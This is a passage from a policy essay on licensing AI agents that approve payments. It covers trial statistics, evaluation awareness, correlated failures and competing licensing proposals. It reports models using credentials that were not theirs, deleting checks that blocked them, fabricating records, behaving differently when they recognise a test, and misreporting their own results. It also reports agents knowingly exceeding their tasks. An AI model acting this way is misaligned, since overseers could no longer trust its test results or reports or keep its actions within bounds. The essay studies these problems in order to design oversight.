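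Software has one advantage over people. A surgeon whose judgement has declined can't return to how she was last year, but a developer can restore the last licensed version of an agent within minutes, provided that the licence requires the developer to keep that version ready.

### What 30,000 clean trials can show

An examiner can put software through more trials in a night than a person could attempt in years. Suppose the agent has a probability *p* of failing any one trial. The probability that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, the examiner looks for the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

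(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 30,000 trials without a failure, the examiner can support a claim that the agent's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A clerk who handles 50 invoices a day would need 600 working days to produce the same evidence. Supporting a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the agent would need roughly 47,000 trials to support the 1 in 10,000 claim.

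The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real work. Running 300 invoices 100 times each doesn't produce independent trials. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, as Otsuka and colleagues note, so the repeats show how consistently the agent handles those 300 invoices. They show very little about how it would handle others.

Fraud violates the second condition, because the examiner draws invoices at random while a fraudster searches for one that works. Even if the agent would accept only 1 fake invoice in 10,000, a fraudster with a copy of the software could test thousands in private and submit one that passes. The 3/*n* bound doesn't cover this kind of search, so the examiner also has to hire people, or use other agents, to try to break the system.

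OpenAI similarly uses adversarial audits of its own models to supplement fixed tests and monitoring during training and use, according to its *How we measure alignment* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the audits caught models using credentials that weren't theirs to finish a task, deleting checks that blocked them and making up records without telling the user. An agent that did any of these things shouldn't be approving payments, no matter how many ordinary invoices it had processed correctly.

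### Agents that notice they are being tested

Like some AI agents, people can tell when they are being tested, and a learner driver checks the mirrors more carefully with an examiner in the car. Professional licensing makes up for this with supervised practice and colleagues who see the person's everyday work. An agent's licence may depend much more heavily on tests, so it matters whether the agent behaves the same way when it is not being tested.

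Current models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked a few closed questions to find out which kind each was. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. The benchmark doesn't establish whether models think about this without being asked, or act differently when they recognise a test.

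Later models are probably better at recognising tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a test environment can seem realistic to one generation of models and artificial to the next. A model can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. An examiner would therefore have to keep rebuilding the test environment as well as adding new questions.

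*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that agents behaved worse in a test than in real use, the opposite of the obvious worry that they behave better when they know someone is watching. The study compared results from a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar decisions in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

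The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took the warning for a trick. In a later experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling agents that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases and the real cases matched only approximately, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

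Eight days later, peralice's LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) described a model that did respond to simply being told about the test. peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But this pattern should worry a licensing body most, because the agent would pass the exam and then take shortcuts at work. Fable 5.2 also sometimes misreported the numbers in its own code, so an examiner should check what an agent did and not rely on its summary.

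Other research doesn't settle which pattern is typical. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of reasoning models with publicly available weights.

An examiner cannot rely on an agent to say when it has noticed that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered its results unreliable. A licensing body might have to do the same, and should have the power to refuse a licence because test results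 are unreliable, without showing that the agent is unsafe.

Test scores are still useful for comparing versions and noticing when an update makes an agent worse, but they shouldn't be the only basis for its payment limit. The banks could also mix fake invoices with real ones, without notice, and cancel any payments the agent approved for the fakes. If an agent runs at 1,000 firms, 30,000 fake invoices would be only 30 per firm. They would arrive through each firm's real systems, without many of the clues that reveal a laboratory test.

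### The same mistake at a thousand firms

Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks. A clerk with that failure rate who does 50 tasks a day makes a mistake about once every 200 working days. A thousand copies of the agent, each doing 50 tasks a day, make about five mistakes a day.

A thousand equally good clerks would also make five mistakes a day between them, but they have different habits, so a fake invoice that gets past one clerk will probably make another suspicious. If it gets past one copy of the agent, it will probably get past most of the others. A fraudster who sent the same 5,000-euro invoice to all 1,000 firms could collect up to five million euros before the firms realised they were using the same agent.

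This makes it hard to set an acceptable failure rate. For the 1,000 copies together to fail as rarely as one clerk, each would need a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, and the examiner would need 30 million trials without a failure to support that claim. Nobody is likely to prepare and mark that many realistic invoices, so the permit has to limit the damage by other means. The regulator could let the agent run at 10 firms, then 100, then 1,000, with time in between to find mistakes. The banks could pause payments when many copies suddenly start paying the same new account.

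A second check on large payments would help only if a person or a different agent did it. Another copy of the same agent would have the same blind spots, and even an agent from another developer might share some of them.

Shared mistakes are also easier to correct. One firm's report can reveal a fault in every copy of an agent, and one update can fix them all, whereas retraining a thousand clerks takes months. This works only if the first firm to find the mistake reports it promptly, so the permit should require prompt reporting.

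### Who has something to lose

A nurse who loses her licence loses the income she trained for years to earn. The threat of that loss influences how she works long before any board investigates her. An agent has no income or career to lose, so the threat of revocation has to influence the companies behind it.

A permit doesn't stop an agent from exceeding it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had knowingly gone beyond their assigned tasks. A bank or other service that receives an agent's request still has to refuse what the permit doesn't allow.

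The incentive can be very strong for a developer, because suspending one version could cost it the income from 1,000 customers at once. Cruise lost its entire driverless service in California in a similar way. An operator may have much less to lose. If the regulator withdraws the agent's licence, Firm A can install a competitor's agent and supervise it just as carelessly. Firm A therefore needs its own revocable permission, with a record that follows the firm from one agent to the next.

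A new name can hide an agent's bad record, as it can in open reviews of agents, and a developer's owners could close the company and open another. The licensing body would therefore have to link each agent to its developer and each developer to the people who control it.

Harsh penalties can also discourage honest reporting. If every reported mistake put the whole service at risk, the developer would have a strong reason to classify mistakes as something else. A regulator could respond mildly to mistakes that the developer reports within a day, and save the heaviest penalties for mistakes the developer hides.

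### Hearings, and services that stop

A nurse gets a hearing because the board may be about to end her livelihood over something she didn't do. Suspending a software agent's licence affects its developer, the firms that operate it and the people who depend on those firms, and their interests may differ. The developer wants the suspension lifted, a firm that lost money may want it to stay, and suppliers want their invoices paid. A hearing with only the developer would leave out most of these interests, so the regulator should at least collect written statements from operators before making a suspension permanent.

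Evidence about an agent's mistake can be much better than evidence about a nurse's, because the agent's task can be repeated exactly and a night shift can't. If an agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the developer can keep a copy of that version, and both sides of the dispute can run the invoice through it again. Because the output can vary, they would need to run it perhaps a thousand times and count the failures. They would also need the agent's memory and tools as they were on the day, and the operator may be the only one who has them. The permit should require the operator to save them as soon as anyone disputes a payment.

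AI agents aren't currently legal entities, but Chan and colleagues note that some scholars think sufficiently capable agents should one day have legal rights. If a legislature granted them such rights, an agent's own interests might also deserve consideration at a hearing on its licence.

Suspending a nurse leaves a gap on one ward, but suspending a version of the invoice agent that runs at 1,000 firms leaves 50,000 invoices a day for people to handle. That would take 1,000 clerks processing 50 invoices a day each, and the firms may no longer employ them. As more firms depend on a version, a fault in it can do more damage, but the regulator will also be more reluctant to suspend it.

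To reduce this problem, the regulator could require every operator to have a replacement ready, such as the previous licensed version or a few people who still know the work, and to practise the switch once a year. The previous version would help only if it didn't have the same fault. Like California's DMV, the regulator could also impose a partial restriction, such as letting the agent pay the electricity company but no new suppliers.

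### Licensing the agent, the developer, the operator or the user

Misra proposes licensing the agent itself in medicine, law and finance. A medical agent, for example, would have to pass tests designed by medical boards, which would check, among other things, whether it refers ambiguous cases to a person. A licensed professional would supervise the agent and remain responsible for its decisions. This is the only main proposal that tests whether the software can do the job. The supervision is less convincing, because nobody can review 50,000 decisions a day, so the supervisor would check a small sample and still be responsible for the rest.

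Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called for an agency to license developers. *The AI Driver's Licence* quotes him as saying that it would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Such an agency would deal directly with the companies that can correct a model. But the company that trained a model may not know that somebody has built an invoice agent with it, and the model's scale is a poor guide to whether that agent pays the right supplier.

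Bovell's *Should AI Agents Require a License?* focuses on who is responsible for the agent. A private person would prove their identity to a licensing body modelled on the card company Visa, and would be responsible for what their agent bought. A company with 100,000 agents would need only one corporate licence, which would cover agents that handle valuable transactions or negotiate with outsiders. The seller would have to check that the licence was valid, and the licensing body could shut down a hacked agent.

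This resembles what Chan and colleagues call identity binding, which means verifying a person's or company's identity and linking it to an agent. They add that the identity needn't be public, as long as the right people can find it after something goes wrong. Knowing there is somebody to sue may make a supplier more willing to deal with an agent. But under Bovell's proposal, an honest, wealthy company could get a licence for an agent that constantly makes mistakes.

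*The AI Driver's Licence* proposes licensing the user. People who wanted to use high-risk AI systems would take an online course and a test, requiring about 5 to 12 hours in total, and suppliers would have to check that their customers had passed. The main purpose is to prevent misuse. The course might teach the finance manager to set sensible limits for the invoice agent and to read approval requests before clicking "yes", but it would not help her see a fault inside the model.

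Under the proposal, a licence is permanent unless new models create a need for more training, which may happen often when developers release new models every few months. The proposal would also let independent organisations issue the licences, with the cheapest and most convenient expected to succeed. This creates the same pressure towards lenient tests as competition between audit firms does.

The proposals also differ in what happens when the agent moves from Firm A to Firm B. The last column of the table is an inference from how each licence would work.

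| Who holds the licence | What it can establish | What it leaves out | At the handover to Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent (Misra) | The version passed tests in its field | Whether anyone can supervise it at scale | Carries over if the version is the same |
| The developer (Altman) | The company meets safety standards | How other firms configure and use the model | Carries over |
| The operator (Bovell's corporate licence) | A known company answers for the agent | Whether the agent is competent | Firm B needs its own |
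| The user (*The AI Driver's Licence*) | The manager has had basic training | Faults in the software | Firm B's manager needs her own |

For an agent that pays invoices without a person's approval, it works best to license both the agent and its operator. Britain similarly has separate permissions for driverless cars and the companies that run them. Nobody would have to repeat 30,000 trials at every handover, but Bovell's version of the operator's licence would also have to test whether Firm B can supervise the agent.

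### Does licensing protect established companies?

*The AI Driver's Licence* concedes that some occupational licences, such as those for florists, have little to do with safety and mainly restrict competition and raise prices. The same could happen with agents, because testing has a large fixed cost. Suppose each realistic trial costs two euros to prepare and mark. The 30,000 trials would then cost 60,000 euros, which is 60 euros per customer for a developer with 1,000 customers and 6,000 euros per customer for one with ten. The smaller developer would have to pay the 60,000 euros again after every change that voided its licence.

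Strict licensing can also drive business underground, since a firm could simply give an unlicensed agent an employee's password.

One option is to require licences only for high-stakes actions. Bovell would exempt agents that fill in forms or help correct code, and consider a licence for those that spend money, sign contracts or move financial assets. The principle is sound, but money is an imperfect measure of the stakes. An agent that reviews job applications, which Bovell would also exempt, could unfairly reject thousands of people, while one that pays a 240-euro electricity bill can do little harm. A better rule would consider how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it. For payments, any threshold should apply to the daily total, or firms would split large invoices into small ones to stay below it.

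The regulator could also scale the required testing with the payment limit. An agent with 3,000 clean trials has a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. If its limit is 500 euros, and a failure can lose at most the whole payment, its expected loss is below 50 cents per payment. The same bound holds for an agent with 30,000 clean trials and a limit of 5,000 euros. A new developer could therefore start with a tenth of the testing and a tenth of the limit, then use its record at real firms to apply for a higher limit.

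This wouldn't remove the advantage of large developers, because a customer with big invoices would still choose the agent with the higher limit. It also wouldn't protect against fraudsters who search for a weakness, so even the smallest developer would have to pay someone to attack its agent before the first firm could use it.
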